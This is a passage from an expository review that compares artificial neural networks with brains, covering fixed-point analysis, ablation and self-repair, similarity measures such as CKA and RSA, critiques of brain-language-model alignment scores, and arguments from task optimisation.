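A second network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at any of 51 frequencies. Its activity moved in loops, each with a fixed point in the middle. The linear approximation at that point predicted the frequency of the wave very well, even though the loops stayed far from any fixed point. For all 51 loops, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one.

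These successes came from deliberately simple tasks, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would help with more complicated ones. The search also needs F, the full equation for how the activity changes, and not just an activity matrix. Researchers have F for an artificial network but not for a monkey's brain. Neuroscientists can instead train an artificial network on the animal's task and analyse that network, or fit an equation to the recordings.

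### A trained network beside prefrontal recordings

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) recorded from two macaques and then trained a network. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, they had to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour, and answer with an eye movement to one of two targets. The recordings covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that mixed several neurons, mostly from separate sessions. The researchers reduced the combined activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find the directions related to motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice.

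The recordings gave evidence against a common explanation for this kind of flexibility, that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved the activity further along the motion direction than moderate motion that it was supposed to judge, but barely affected its choices. The directions for motion and for choice also stayed much the same in both contexts, which counted against two other explanations. The evidence from colour was less clear, because one monkey's colour signal was partly consistent with early filtering.

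The researchers then trained a recurrent network on a similar task without specifying a solution. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, and they could analyze how it solved the task. It had an approximate line attractor, which is a row of nearly fixed points. Activity stays wherever an input has pushed it along this line, so the network can store a running total of the evidence. The network also had what they called a selection vector, which determines how far a given input moves the activity along the line.

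A system with two dimensions shows how such a mechanism can work. Suppose the line attractor is the horizontal axis, and a pulse of motion evidence pushes the activity from (0, 0) straight up to (0, 1). In one context, activity above the line slides back diagonally and lands at (1, 0), so the running total has grown by 1. In the other context it drops straight back to (0, 0), and the evidence is lost. The movement along the line is the inner product of the push with the selection vector, which is (1, 1) in the first context and (1, 0) in the second:

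(0, 1)·(1, 1) = 1
(0, 1)·(1, 0) = 0

The input and the line are the same in both cases, and only the local slopes differ. They can differ because the network is nonlinear, so its linear approximation changes when the context signal moves the activity to another region. A system that was linear everywhere would treat the motion the same way in both contexts.

How well the brain matches this solution is a separate question. Mante and colleagues compared the network with the recordings only qualitatively. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, went back to the same recordings and fitted linear equations to them directly:

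xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ

Here x is a compressed description of the activity, u is the sensory input, A describes how the activity changes by itself, and B describes how the input enters. In one version of the model, only A could differ between the two contexts, as in the trained network. In another, only B could. These two versions fitted about equally well, while a version in which neither could differ fitted much worse.

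The results support local linearity, since within each context the linear model did about as well as a more flexible one that could capture nonlinear changes over time. The mechanism is much less certain. The version with a changing B relies on subtle differences in how the input arrives, an explanation that had looked unlikely from plots of the activity. The fixed-point analysis was right about the artificial network, but a network can perform the monkey's task and resemble its recordings and still work differently from the monkey. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues point out that their second mechanism requires specific properties of the sensory areas that supply the input, so recordings from those areas could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

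### Linear approximation in a transformer

Transformers have no recurrence within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token. A recurrent network can also be unrolled into a stack of layers, one for each time step, as Yang and Wang explain, but all of these layers have the same weights. A state that one step leaves unchanged is therefore a fixed point of every step. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the next layer may well change a state that the previous one left unchanged. Text generation does have a loop, since each new token joins the input for the next pass, but it runs through the words as well as the internal activity.

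The nearest counterpart is to linearise the forward pass around one particular input. A researcher runs the model on a sentence, then uses a single backward pass to compute the slope of the output with respect to every unit's activity. Multiplying a unit's activity by its slope estimates the effect of silencing that unit. In a network of ReLU units, the estimate is exact as long as silencing the unit doesn't switch any later unit on or off.

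The estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.96 and the next stage computes tanh(2x). The slope there is 0.17, so the estimated loss from silencing the unit is 0.96 × 0.17 = 0.16. The true loss is 0.96, because the output drops to zero. The estimate is too low because the curve is almost flat at 0.96 but steep near zero. One remedy, integrated gradients, uses the average slope between zero and the actual activity, which is 1 here and gives the right answer. Lindsay (2023), in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a study that used this method to find the units a language model needs for particular facts, such as the capital of Ireland. Changing the activity of as few as four units was enough to control whether the model produced the fact.

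### Ablating units whose effects don't add

In an artificial network, it is often simplest to silence the unit and see. The result is exact, but nonlinearity makes it hard to interpret. Suppose two units, A and B, both have an activity of 1, and the next stage outputs the larger of the two. Compare this with a stage that outputs the smaller:

| Silenced | Larger of A and B | Smaller of A and B |
|---|---|---|
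| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, removing either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second case, each unit seems to account for the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the output was only 1.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a fair way to divide such an effect. It is the average loss that a unit's removal causes over all the orders in which one could remove the units. When the output is the larger of the two, silencing A first costs 0 and silencing it after B costs 1:

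½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

B also gets ½, so the two shares add up to the total. With many units, the calculation takes a lot of computation, because n units can be silenced in 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 units. In practice, researchers use a random sample of orders. In an animal, each combination would require a new experiment.

Shapley values can also be the same whether two units back each other up or depend on each other. If the output is the smaller of the two, each unit again gets ½, even though the units now depend on each other and in the earlier case they backed each other up. The four results in each column of the table distinguish these cases, so testing units in pairs is valuable in both fields. Experiments on the two halves of the mouse's motor cortex did this and found that silencing one half had a very different result from silencing both.

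Sometimes a second lesion even compensates for the first. In zebra finches, damage to part of HVC, a region that controls song, disrupts singing for about a week. Thompson, Wu and colleagues report in *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches is Facilitated by Lesion* that the song recovered more readily when they also destroyed a second pathway, which seems to have been adding variability to it. A researcher who added up the separate effects of the two lesions would be unlikely to predict this recovery.

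### What a silenced part was contributing

Silencing a unit can impair a system even when the unit carries no information. In the small table of four pictures, unit 3 always has an activity of 5, so it carries no information about which picture is showing. Suppose the next stage adds the activities of units 1 and 3 and classifies a picture as an animal when the sum exceeds 9. The sums are 13 for the cat, 12 for the dog, 6 for the car and 7 for the truck, so it classifies all four correctly. With unit 3 set to zero, the sums are 8, 7, 1 and 2, and it no longer classifies any picture as an animal. This ablation makes unit 3 look essential for recognising animals, although setting it to its average of 5 would change nothing. For this reason, interpretability researchers often replace a unit's activity with its average, or with its activity for a different input, rather than with zero.

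Much the same seems to happen in brains. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, the zebra finch song region mentioned earlier, which sends excitatory signals to HVC. When they destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds sang normally as soon as they resumed singing, two days later. In five other birds, they briefly silenced Nif with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. Those birds began to sing within about 20 minutes, but their songs degraded into something like the babbling of a young bird. The same dose just outside Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

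Experimenters found a similar result in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted this skill, but rats with permanent damage to the same area performed it as well as before when they were first tested, five to ten days after the damage. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same pattern.

To find out why, the researchers recorded from HVC in birds while they destroyed Nif on one side. Activity in HVC immediately dropped sharply, then recovered over the following hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. The more of Nif they destroyed, the more the activity in HVC changed. They reproduced the recovery in a computer model by letting each HVC neuron adjust its threshold until it was as active as before, but they could not exclude other explanations.

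Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on the region's activity at the time but not on any essential information from the region. An "instructive" region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system doesn't have. Unit 3 is permissive, and Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, though it helps young birds learn to sing. Briefly silencing a region does not show which of the two roles it has.

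Permanent lesions also have drawbacks as a test. The traditional objection is that the animal has time to relearn the task with the rest of its brain. Otchy and colleagues avoided this by choosing skills that the animals couldn't practise in the meantime, which is impossible for something like seeing or walking. Normal performance after a lesion also doesn't mean that the brain has returned to normal. Torok's *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* describes finches that recovered their song more than 70 days after a toxin had permanently impaired neurons in HVC, although activity in the song circuit was still altered at that point.

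If ablating a part changes behaviour, then the behaviour depended on that part in the state tested, given how the experimenter replaced the part's activity. The change doesn't show which computation the part performs, or that the part contributes any information. An ablation with no effect shows even less, because another part may have taken over the ablated part's role.

### Compensation in language models

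Other components can take over a lost component's function immediately. Some language models, for example, partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel in a layer. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and Hu and colleagues take their example from Rushing and Nanda (2024). Self-repair could arise from a backup, as when the next stage takes the larger of two signals.

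Another possible source is that transformers rescale the running vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose the vector is the sum of two heads' outputs, (2, 1) and (2, 2). The sum is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so dividing by the length gives a first entry of 0.8. Without the first head, the vector is (2, 2), and its first entry after rescaling is 0.71. The first head supplied half of the original first entry, but removing it lowers the rescaled entry by only 12%, because what remains is divided by a smaller length.

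In an artificial network, a researcher can separate a head's own contribution from the compensation by later components. The researcher first silences the head, holds all later components at their earlier values, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher then lets the later components respond and measures the change again. The difference between the two measurements is the self-repair. This method requires complete control over the activity, which no one has in a brain.

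Ablation can be used on both finches and language models, but a small effect doesn't mean the same thing in each because they compensate differently. In the finches, compensation took hours or days, and the neurons probably changed. In a language model, it happens within a single pass, with the weights fixed, so silencing the head for a thousand more prompts would not produce any further recovery. A language model therefore has no equivalent of the difference between a temporary and a permanent lesion, unless someone keeps training the damaged model.

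### Double dissociation and functional localisers

Neuropsychologists, who study patients with brain damage, have long compared tasks to learn more from lesions. If damage to one area harms reading but not arithmetic, that is a single dissociation, which may only mean that reading is harder. Suppose both tasks draw on one pool of 100 units, and reading needs 80 of them while arithmetic needs 50. Losing any 30 units would then harm reading and spare arithmetic, but no loss of units could harm arithmetic and spare reading. If damage to a second area does harm arithmetic and spare reading, the two results form a double dissociation, which rules out the hypothesis that the tasks differ only in how much of a common pool they need.

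A double dissociation shows that each task needs something the other doesn't, but not that the brain or the network contains two separate modules. Suppose reading depends on units 1 and 2, and arithmetic on units 2 and 3. Silencing unit 1 harms only reading, and silencing unit 3 harms only arithmetic. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both tasks use unit 2.

A second kind of comparison controls for the amount of damage. In one study that Lindsay reviews, mice and an artificial network both learned a complex task made up of simpler ones they already knew. Silencing the network's units that encoded the value of possible actions slowed its learning, while silencing other units did not. Without the second result, the slowdown might have come from losing units of any kind.

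Researchers have to find a part that might serve a particular function before they can silence it. In brain imaging, they often use a functional localiser, a short test that identifies the relevant area separately in each person. For language, people typically read sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers keep the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. Functional localisation is among the methods that He and colleagues list as ones interpretability researchers could adopt from neuroscience.

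AlKhamissi and colleagues did so in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They used a localiser of this kind to find the units in language models that responded most selectively to sentences, then silenced them. The models became much worse at language tasks, whereas silencing randomly chosen units did far less harm. When they used localisers for reasoning and social understanding, the results varied from model to model.

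A localiser that selects the top 1% of 100,000 units will return 1,000 units even if all 100,000 respond at random, so researchers have to confirm the preference on new sentences. Selective units can also be unimportant, as the ablations in image classifiers showed, and only silencing them tests whether the network depends on them. Silencing random units is a good control for the number of units lost, but a stricter control would also match their layer and usual level of activity, since silencing very active units disturbs a network more.

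Showing that the units are specific to language is even harder. Language models begin almost every task by processing text, so a model that can no longer process sentences will also fail at arithmetic word problems. Researchers can test people's arithmetic with symbols or their reasoning with pictures. To show specificity in a language model, they would need tasks that require little grammar or vocabulary, and a second set of units whose removal impairs those tasks but not language.

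## Hierarchy and the comparison of processing stages

Researchers who compare a brain with an artificial network often ask which network layer corresponds to which brain area. In doing so, they assume that both process their input in stages. Both are "hierarchical", but the word can refer to the order of the connections, the complexity of the features or how abstract the features are, and a system can have one of these without the others.

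### Order, complexity and abstraction

In the order of connections, one stage comes before another if it supplies the other's input. Engineers can read this order from a network's program, but anatomists have to trace nerve fibres to find it in the brain. In primates, the main route for recognising objects runs from the first visual area of the cortex, V1, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

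Barrett and colleagues describe a similar increase in the complexity of the patterns that units respond to along the visual pathway and through convolutional networks. In both, early units respond to edges, later ones to more complicated patterns, and the last ones to particular objects. Receptive fields also grow from stage to stage, partly because of the wiring in a convolutional network. If each unit takes input from a patch three units wide in the layer below, a unit in the first layer covers a patch of the image 3 pixels wide, one in the second layer 5 and one in the third 7. But the patterns that units prefer within those patches depend on training.

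How abstract a stage is depends on which differences between inputs it disregards. A unit that responds only to one exact photograph prefers a complex pattern, but it is less abstract than a unit that responds to chairs seen from any angle. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, measured abstraction in two macaques. They trained linear classifiers to sort pictures into eight categories from activity at 128 recording sites in V4 or 168 in IT. When the objects kept the same position, size and orientation, the V4 classifiers did as well as the IT classifiers and human volunteers. When the objects varied widely in all three, the V4 classifiers became much less accurate, but the IT classifiers still matched the humans. V4 is the main cortical source of input to IT, so it presumably had much of the necessary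 information, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use.

The layers of a transformer language model are connected in a clear order, but this doesn't guarantee that later layers draw on longer spans of text or represent more abstract features. Attention lets even the first layer draw on words far back in the text. The last layers have to produce the next token, which is a specific word or fragment, so the most abstract layer may lie in the middle.

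| | Visual pathway | Convolutional network | Transformer for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of connections | A main route, with feedback and shortcuts | Fixed, and strict in simple designs | Fixed, with a shortcut around every layer |
| Complexity of features | Grows from V1 to IT | Grows in networks trained to recognise objects | Not set by the wiring |
| Abstraction | Greater in IT than in V4 | Grows towards the output in networks trained to recognise objects | Need not peak at the last layer |

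### Feedback and shortcuts

Feedback can give an area more than one place in the processing order. Suppose area A sends signals to area B, which sends signals back. A's first response depends only on the stimulus, but its later response also depends on B. If a researcher unrolls this loop in time, as with a recurrent network, A is both the first stage and the third. Yamins and colleagues averaged each site's activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so each average combined the initial response with any feedback that arrived in that window.

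Shortcuts blur the order in a different way. In a transformer, and in the image networks called ResNets, each layer adds its result to its input:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + Fₙ(xₙ)

The signal can therefore pass through a layer or skip it. If the functions F are linear, there are eight routes through three layers: one skips every layer, three pass through one layer, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Neighbouring layers also share much of their content, because each starts from the previous layer's total. A tiny difference in similarity scores can therefore move a brain area's best-matching layer far up or down the network.

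### Measures of similarity

With regression, a researcher predicts each unit in the brain from the units of one layer. The researcher fits the weights on some of the stimuli, and the score is the share of variance that the prediction explains for the rest. The researcher repeats this for every layer and assigns the brain area to the layer with the best average or median score. Because regression only predicts the brain area from the layer, it ignores features that the layer has and the area lacks. A layer that represents both colour and shape can perfectly predict an area that represents only colour, although that area could not predict the layer's responses to shape.

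Canonical correlation analysis treats the two systems alike. With activity matrices X and Y for the same stimuli, it finds the weights a and b that

maximise corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and the researcher averages the correlations. CCA ignores how much variance each pair accounts for, so a weak shared signal counts as much as a strong one. It also finds perfect correlations between unrelated systems if they have as many units as there are stimuli. A variant called SVCCA therefore first discards the directions with little variance. As Barrett and colleagues recount, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to show that a network's early layers reach their final representations earlier in training than its late layers. They also compared two differently designed networks trained on the same task and found that the early layers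 were similar but the late ones were not.

RSA correlates the distances between responses to different stimuli in one system with the corresponding distances in the other. It is insensitive to rotations of the activity and changes in its overall scale. The result also depends on the researcher's choice of distance and correlation measures.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related. After subtracting each unit's mean, the researcher multiplies the rows for stimuli i and j entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives an entry Kᵢⱼ for one system and Lᵢⱼ for the other. In the linear version,

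CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of stimuli, including each stimulus paired with itself. Like RSA, linear CKA ignores rotation and overall scale.

A small example shows how far these measures can differ. Two systems, each with two units, respond to the same four stimuli. In the first system the responses form a square, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second the first unit responds three times as strongly, which stretches the square into a rectangle at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Regression only has to multiply or divide the first unit by 3, so it fits perfectly in both directions. For linear CKA,

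CKA = 160 / √(32 × 1,312) = 0.78

| Measure | Score for the square and the rectangle | Does stretching one axis matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | No |
| CCA | 1 | No |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | Yes |
| RSA, correlating the distances | 0.56 | Yes |
| RSA, correlating the ranks of the distances | 0.87 | Yes, if it changes the order of the distances |

The RSA scores use straight-line distances. Each score is correct under its own measure's definition of similarity. If the next stage computes weighted sums without noise, it can extract the same information from the square as from the rectangle, so a score of 1 is reasonable. But if each unit has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a readout that uses only the sign of the first unit is right 84% of the time for the square and 99.9% for the rectangle. The stretch therefore matters more in a noisy brain than in a noiseless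 network.

CKA scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Suppose a system has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a copy of it differs only in that the first unit responds 100 times as strongly. The second unit would contribute only about 0.01% of the copy's variance, yet CKA between the two systems would still be 0.71. CKA and the other measures discussed here also give a perfect score when one system is a rotated copy of the other, even though rotation changes the tuning of individual units and can change what a layer of ReLU units computes.

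### The match in the monkey's visual system

Yamins and colleagues used regression to compare their recordings from monkeys with a four-layer convolutional network. They had selected the network for its ability to recognise objects in a separate set of pictures, without using neural data. They then showed the monkeys and the network 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, fitted the regression weights on some of the pictures and tested the predictions on others.

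Each successive layer predicted IT better than the last. After correction for random variation between trials, the top layer explained 48.5% of the variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The third layer predicted V4 best, ahead of both the top and bottom layers. It explained 51.7% of the variance in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best control model.

The V4 result is more surprising, because Yamins and colleagues had selected the network only for its final output. As a control, they considered a hypothetical observer who knew every object's category. This observer predicted IT better than chance but less well than the network did, and it explained effectively none of the variance in V4. Knowing the categories therefore could not have produced the match with V4. They suggest that the pressure to recognise objects shaped the middle stages of both the network and the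 brain.

The network's similarity structure was also very close to that of IT, but this is not independent support, because the RSA used IT responses predicted by the regression, which had already fitted the network's activity to the brain. The order of the stages is also modest evidence, because with four layers, V4's best layer would come before IT's in 6 of 16 cases if both layers were picked at random.

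### Later tests of the match

Later studies have mostly found the same order. *STSBench*, a dataset paper on another visual pathway, summarises work in which early layers predict V1 and later ones predict V4 and IT. The correspondence is often loose. *Predicting eye movement patterns from fMRI responses to natural scenes* reconstructed the layers of a network from human brain activity, then used the reconstructions to predict where people looked. For V1, predictions were best from the second and third pooling layers, and for V2 from the second to fourth. For V3 and the human counterpart of V4, predictions improved roughly steadily towards the higher layers.

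The match also depends on the network's training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1. But the two areas matched the same layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, and in an untrained network with random weights. All of these networks have ordered layers, so ordered layers alone are not enough to reproduce the order of brain areas.

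A network can predict brain scans well without being trained on a visual task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* reports that networks trained only to predict brain scans did so about as well as leading networks trained on tasks. We therefore can't tell from accurate predictions which task, if any, shaped the brain area.

### Simple features behind language scores

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for language, testing 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the variance they considered explainable in one dataset. They took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found that much simpler features accounted for most of GPT2-XL's score.

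The first problem was how the test data were chosen. In the main dataset, people read short passages in a scanner, which recorded one image of brain activity per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned individual sentences to training and testing at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a regression can succeed using only information about which passage a sentence came from. Feghhi and colleagues built features that represented only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were close together, with no information about the words. These features predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did.

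Holding out whole passages also changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored highest, from the early and late layers under random assignment to the middle layers. The two sets of layer scores were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Anyone who matched layers with brain areas using random assignment could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about which layers resemble the brain.

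Feghhi and colleagues then examined why language models with random weights score well above chance. A sentence's length and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of the untrained model's score in one experiment and 100% in the other. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that the transformer's design makes it brain-like even before training. An untrained model can carry information about length and position by accident. Suppose a unit responds to each token with an average of 0.1. If a researcher sums its activity over a sentence, the total is about 0.8 for 8 tokens and 1.2 for 12, so it reflects the sentence's length. The vectors that the model uses to mark each token's position also carry information about the sentence's position.

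The trained model did better, but most of its score also had a simple explanation:

| Features | Share of the trained model's score, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Adding a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Adding word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The scores were small. GPT2-XL explained about 3% to 4% of the variance in the scans, without correction for noise. In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's score. In the third, GPT2-XL predicted no better than chance when the researchers held out whole stories.

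These results undermine the claim that high scores on these datasets show that language models and brains process sentences in similar ways, but they do not show that such similarities are absent. Feghhi and colleagues note that they had little data per person and that complex features might contribute more in larger datasets. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that training improved the scores of three kinds of language model, though a model's ability to predict words was a poor guide to its score. Judging by Feghhi and colleagues' results, much of the improvement may come from learning what individual words mean.

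Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls to recordings of people hearing natural speech. Word onsets or word rate had a detectable effect on the recordings in two of the three main datasets, and a model whose activity changes with every word could predict that effect without representing meaning. Each comparison therefore had to beat both simple baselines and control features, such as model activity shifted in time or random numbers with the same dimensions. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the simple baseline, but none passed the full prediction test.

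Jia's result is weaker evidence than it appears from the total of 414 comparisons. Of these, 378 came from a single dataset. Only 35 of the 414 had a positive correlation between prediction and recording, which means that many of the 196 that beat the baseline still predicted badly. Jia also tested whether one brain would pass as a model of another, using the part of the procedure that compares patterns across brain regions. Repeated recordings passed all nine summary tests in one dataset, but comparisons between different people passed none in another. A language model's failure on that second dataset is little evidence against the model, because a human brain failed there too.

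### Different winners under different measures

How good a vision model looks can also depend on the choice of measure. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. For each brain area, they treated a model as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Several models usually qualified, although they differed in design, training task and training data.

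They also used one person's brain to predict another's, as a benchmark for the models. The best models equalled or beat this benchmark in almost all areas under linear regression, but showed no sign of reaching it under RSA. So whether a model resembles a brain as closely as another brain does can depend on the measure. Höfling and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which different measures also ranked models inconsistently.

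A model may predict a person's brain activity better than another person's brain does because the recordings from the other person contain noise, the model's activity does not, and the model may offer the regression thousands of useful features. Better prediction therefore doesn't make the model more brain-like than the other brain. Lindsay adds that in the recurrent networks where similarity analysis picked up features unrelated to function, some features of the dynamics gave more consistent information about the computation. Similarity between stages is therefore sometimes the wrong thing to measure, even when the measure works as intended.

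### Brains as the standard for models

Defenders of brain–model comparison mostly accept that scores need a better standard. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should differ from brains no more than brains differ from one another, both in behaviour and in internal activity. Researchers would calculate the distances between every pair of brains and between the model and each brain, then test whether the two sets of distances come from the same distribution.

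This standard can make a seemingly mediocre score look much better. Yamins and colleagues' network explained 48.5% of the variance in IT. If another monkey's neurons had explained 54% by the same method, the network would have scored about 90% by this standard. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals on some common benchmarks, including recordings from macaque IT. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models are still far below the consistency between animals.

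Feather and colleagues also respond to Malhotra and Bowers's argument that models predict IT largely because both respond to the backgrounds of pictures. They reply that IT represents properties other than an object's category, so a good model should predict those responses too. This reply is persuasive when the brain area does represent the supposed confound, but it doesn't justify scores that come from slow drift in a scanner signal. It also doesn't support the claim that a model processes sentences like a brain if the model's score comes mostly from sentence length.

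In practice, the proposed test is too easy to pass with few animals. Two monkeys give one distance between brains and two between the model and a brain. Even if the model is further from both monkeys than they are from each other, a test that ranks the three distances cannot give a p-value below 1/3. Feather and colleagues also require that the model's distances not be systematically larger, but two monkeys are too few to establish that.

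### Proposals for stricter comparison

Höfling and colleagues would judge a model by its similarity to several brain areas at once. For example, V1 in one person's brain might predict another person's V1, V4 and IT with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two models might both predict V1 with a score of 0.5, but the first scores 0.4 for V4 and 0.3 for IT, while the second scores 0.55 and 0.6. Only the first model reproduces the brain's decline in scores from V1 to IT, so its scores have a correlation of 1 with the brain's, compared with −1 for the second model.

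In the real data, these patterns were stable from person to person, and no model matched the brains as well as they matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that scored highest overall on the usual measures, often did badly on this one. Its regression scores were about as high for V1 as for higher areas, so it was useful for prediction but a doubtful model of V1 in particular. Because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, even a model with scores of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 would match the pattern perfectly. Höfling and colleagues therefore require a model to both match the pattern and score well, which ruled out most of the remaining models for most areas.

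Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, restrict how far a researcher may transform a model's activity before comparing it with a brain's. They look for the strictest set of functions that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's, then allow only those functions when mapping between model and brain. The mapping must work in both directions, so a model can't match the brain well just by having all of the brain's features plus many others.

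In the example of the square and the rectangle, the model would fail if the animals' responses differed only by rotation, because no allowed function could turn the square into the rectangle. It would pass if some animals' responses were stretched versions of others'. Basing the choice of measure on observed variation among brains is better than basing it on convenience. Thobani and colleagues report that their restricted mappings still predict neural activity very accurately and are better at distinguishing between mechanisms.

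Even a strict comparison of activity remains correlational. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, accept that language models capture dimensions relevant to how people process language, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone infers a shared mechanism. Höfling and colleagues also call for rigorous causal tests. If a layer and a brain area perform the same step, changing the same feature in each should have similar effects on later stages.

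## Task optimisation and the expectation of similar solutions

Researchers who expect a layer of an artificial network to perform the same step as a brain area usually appeal to task optimisation, since the network's weights were not copied from a brain. Training shaped the network to recognise objects, evolution and learning shaped the monkey's visual system to do much the same, and there may be only a few good ways to do it. High dimensionality and nonlinearity can make a method suitable for both systems, but only task optimisation gives researchers a reason to expect the same findings in both.

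### How a hard task could force a solution

The argument from similar solutions assumes that systems with similar tasks and constraints arrive at similar solutions. One reason to believe this is that a hard task may have few solutions that such systems can reach. Cao and Yamins (2021) defend this idea as the "contravariance principle" in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*: as a task gets harder, the range of networks that can perform it shrinks. Suppose a system has two inputs, each on or off. There are four input patterns and 16 possible rules for which patterns produce a response. A task that settles the right answer for one pattern leaves 8 of these rules, a task that settles two leaves 4, and a task that settles all four leaves one.

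But even a task that determines the correct answer for every input can be solved by different mechanisms, as the two ways of computing "one or the other but not both" showed. A hard task can force a particular mechanism only if the network's resources are also limited, for example by a fixed number of units. The principle therefore concerns networks of a given size and design.

Cao and Yamins support their view with a version of the "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Convolutional networks predict activity in V4 and IT without being trained on neural data, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if their training task had nothing to do with how those areas work. Cao and Yamins compare this success to that of Maxwell's equations, which physicists built from measurements of electricity and magnetism and which turned out to contain the speed of light.

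The argument depends on how surprising the match is. If a network would score well 90% of the time when it shares the brain's mechanism and 1% of the time when it doesn't, a good score multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 90. If it would score well 60% of the time without sharing the mechanism, a good score multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Cao and Yamins point out that untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong area and neurons from other brain areas all predicted the monkeys' neurons less well, so a good score in vision is at least somewhat surprising. A good score was much less surprising for language models, because sentence length and position explained nearly all of an untrained model's score.

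### What a brain optimises

Engineers know the task of an artificial network because they chose it. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards and colleagues (2019) propose that neuroscientists explain brains the way one would explain such a network, by its objective, learning rule and architecture. A description of these three would be much shorter than a list of what every neuron does. In Cao and Yamins's version, the brain's objective is some goal related to fitness, its architecture is its anatomy, and its learning rule is evolution together with learning during life.

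Behaviour alone may not reveal the objective. Suppose a rat always chooses the arm of a maze with the most food. It might be maximising calories or sweetness, and if all the food in the experiment is sweet, both objectives predict the same choices. The experimenter needs a food that distinguishes the two objectives, such as a sweetener without calories. Good predictions of neural activity don't establish the objective either, because networks can make them without training on any visual task.

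A brain area may also serve several goals. Suppose recognising objects works best when some property x of a circuit equals 1, and reaching for them works best when x equals 3. If the pressures have strengths a and b, the best compromise minimises

a(x − 1)² + b(x − 3)²

and lies at x = (a + 3b)/(a + b). With equal pressures this is 2, but if recognition matters nine times as much it is 1.2. A researcher who knew both goals but not their relative importance would still not know what solution to expect.

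Cao and Yamins accept that brains need not be optimal at anything. Energy use, development and the available proteins limit what evolution can build, and some features may result from chance. A task may also have had several possible solutions, only one of which happened to evolve and was then inherited. Humans and monkeys could share such a solution because of common ancestry, even if the task did not require it. Artificial networks are a useful comparison because they share no ancestors with monkeys, although engineers borrowed the convolutional design from findings about the visual cortex.

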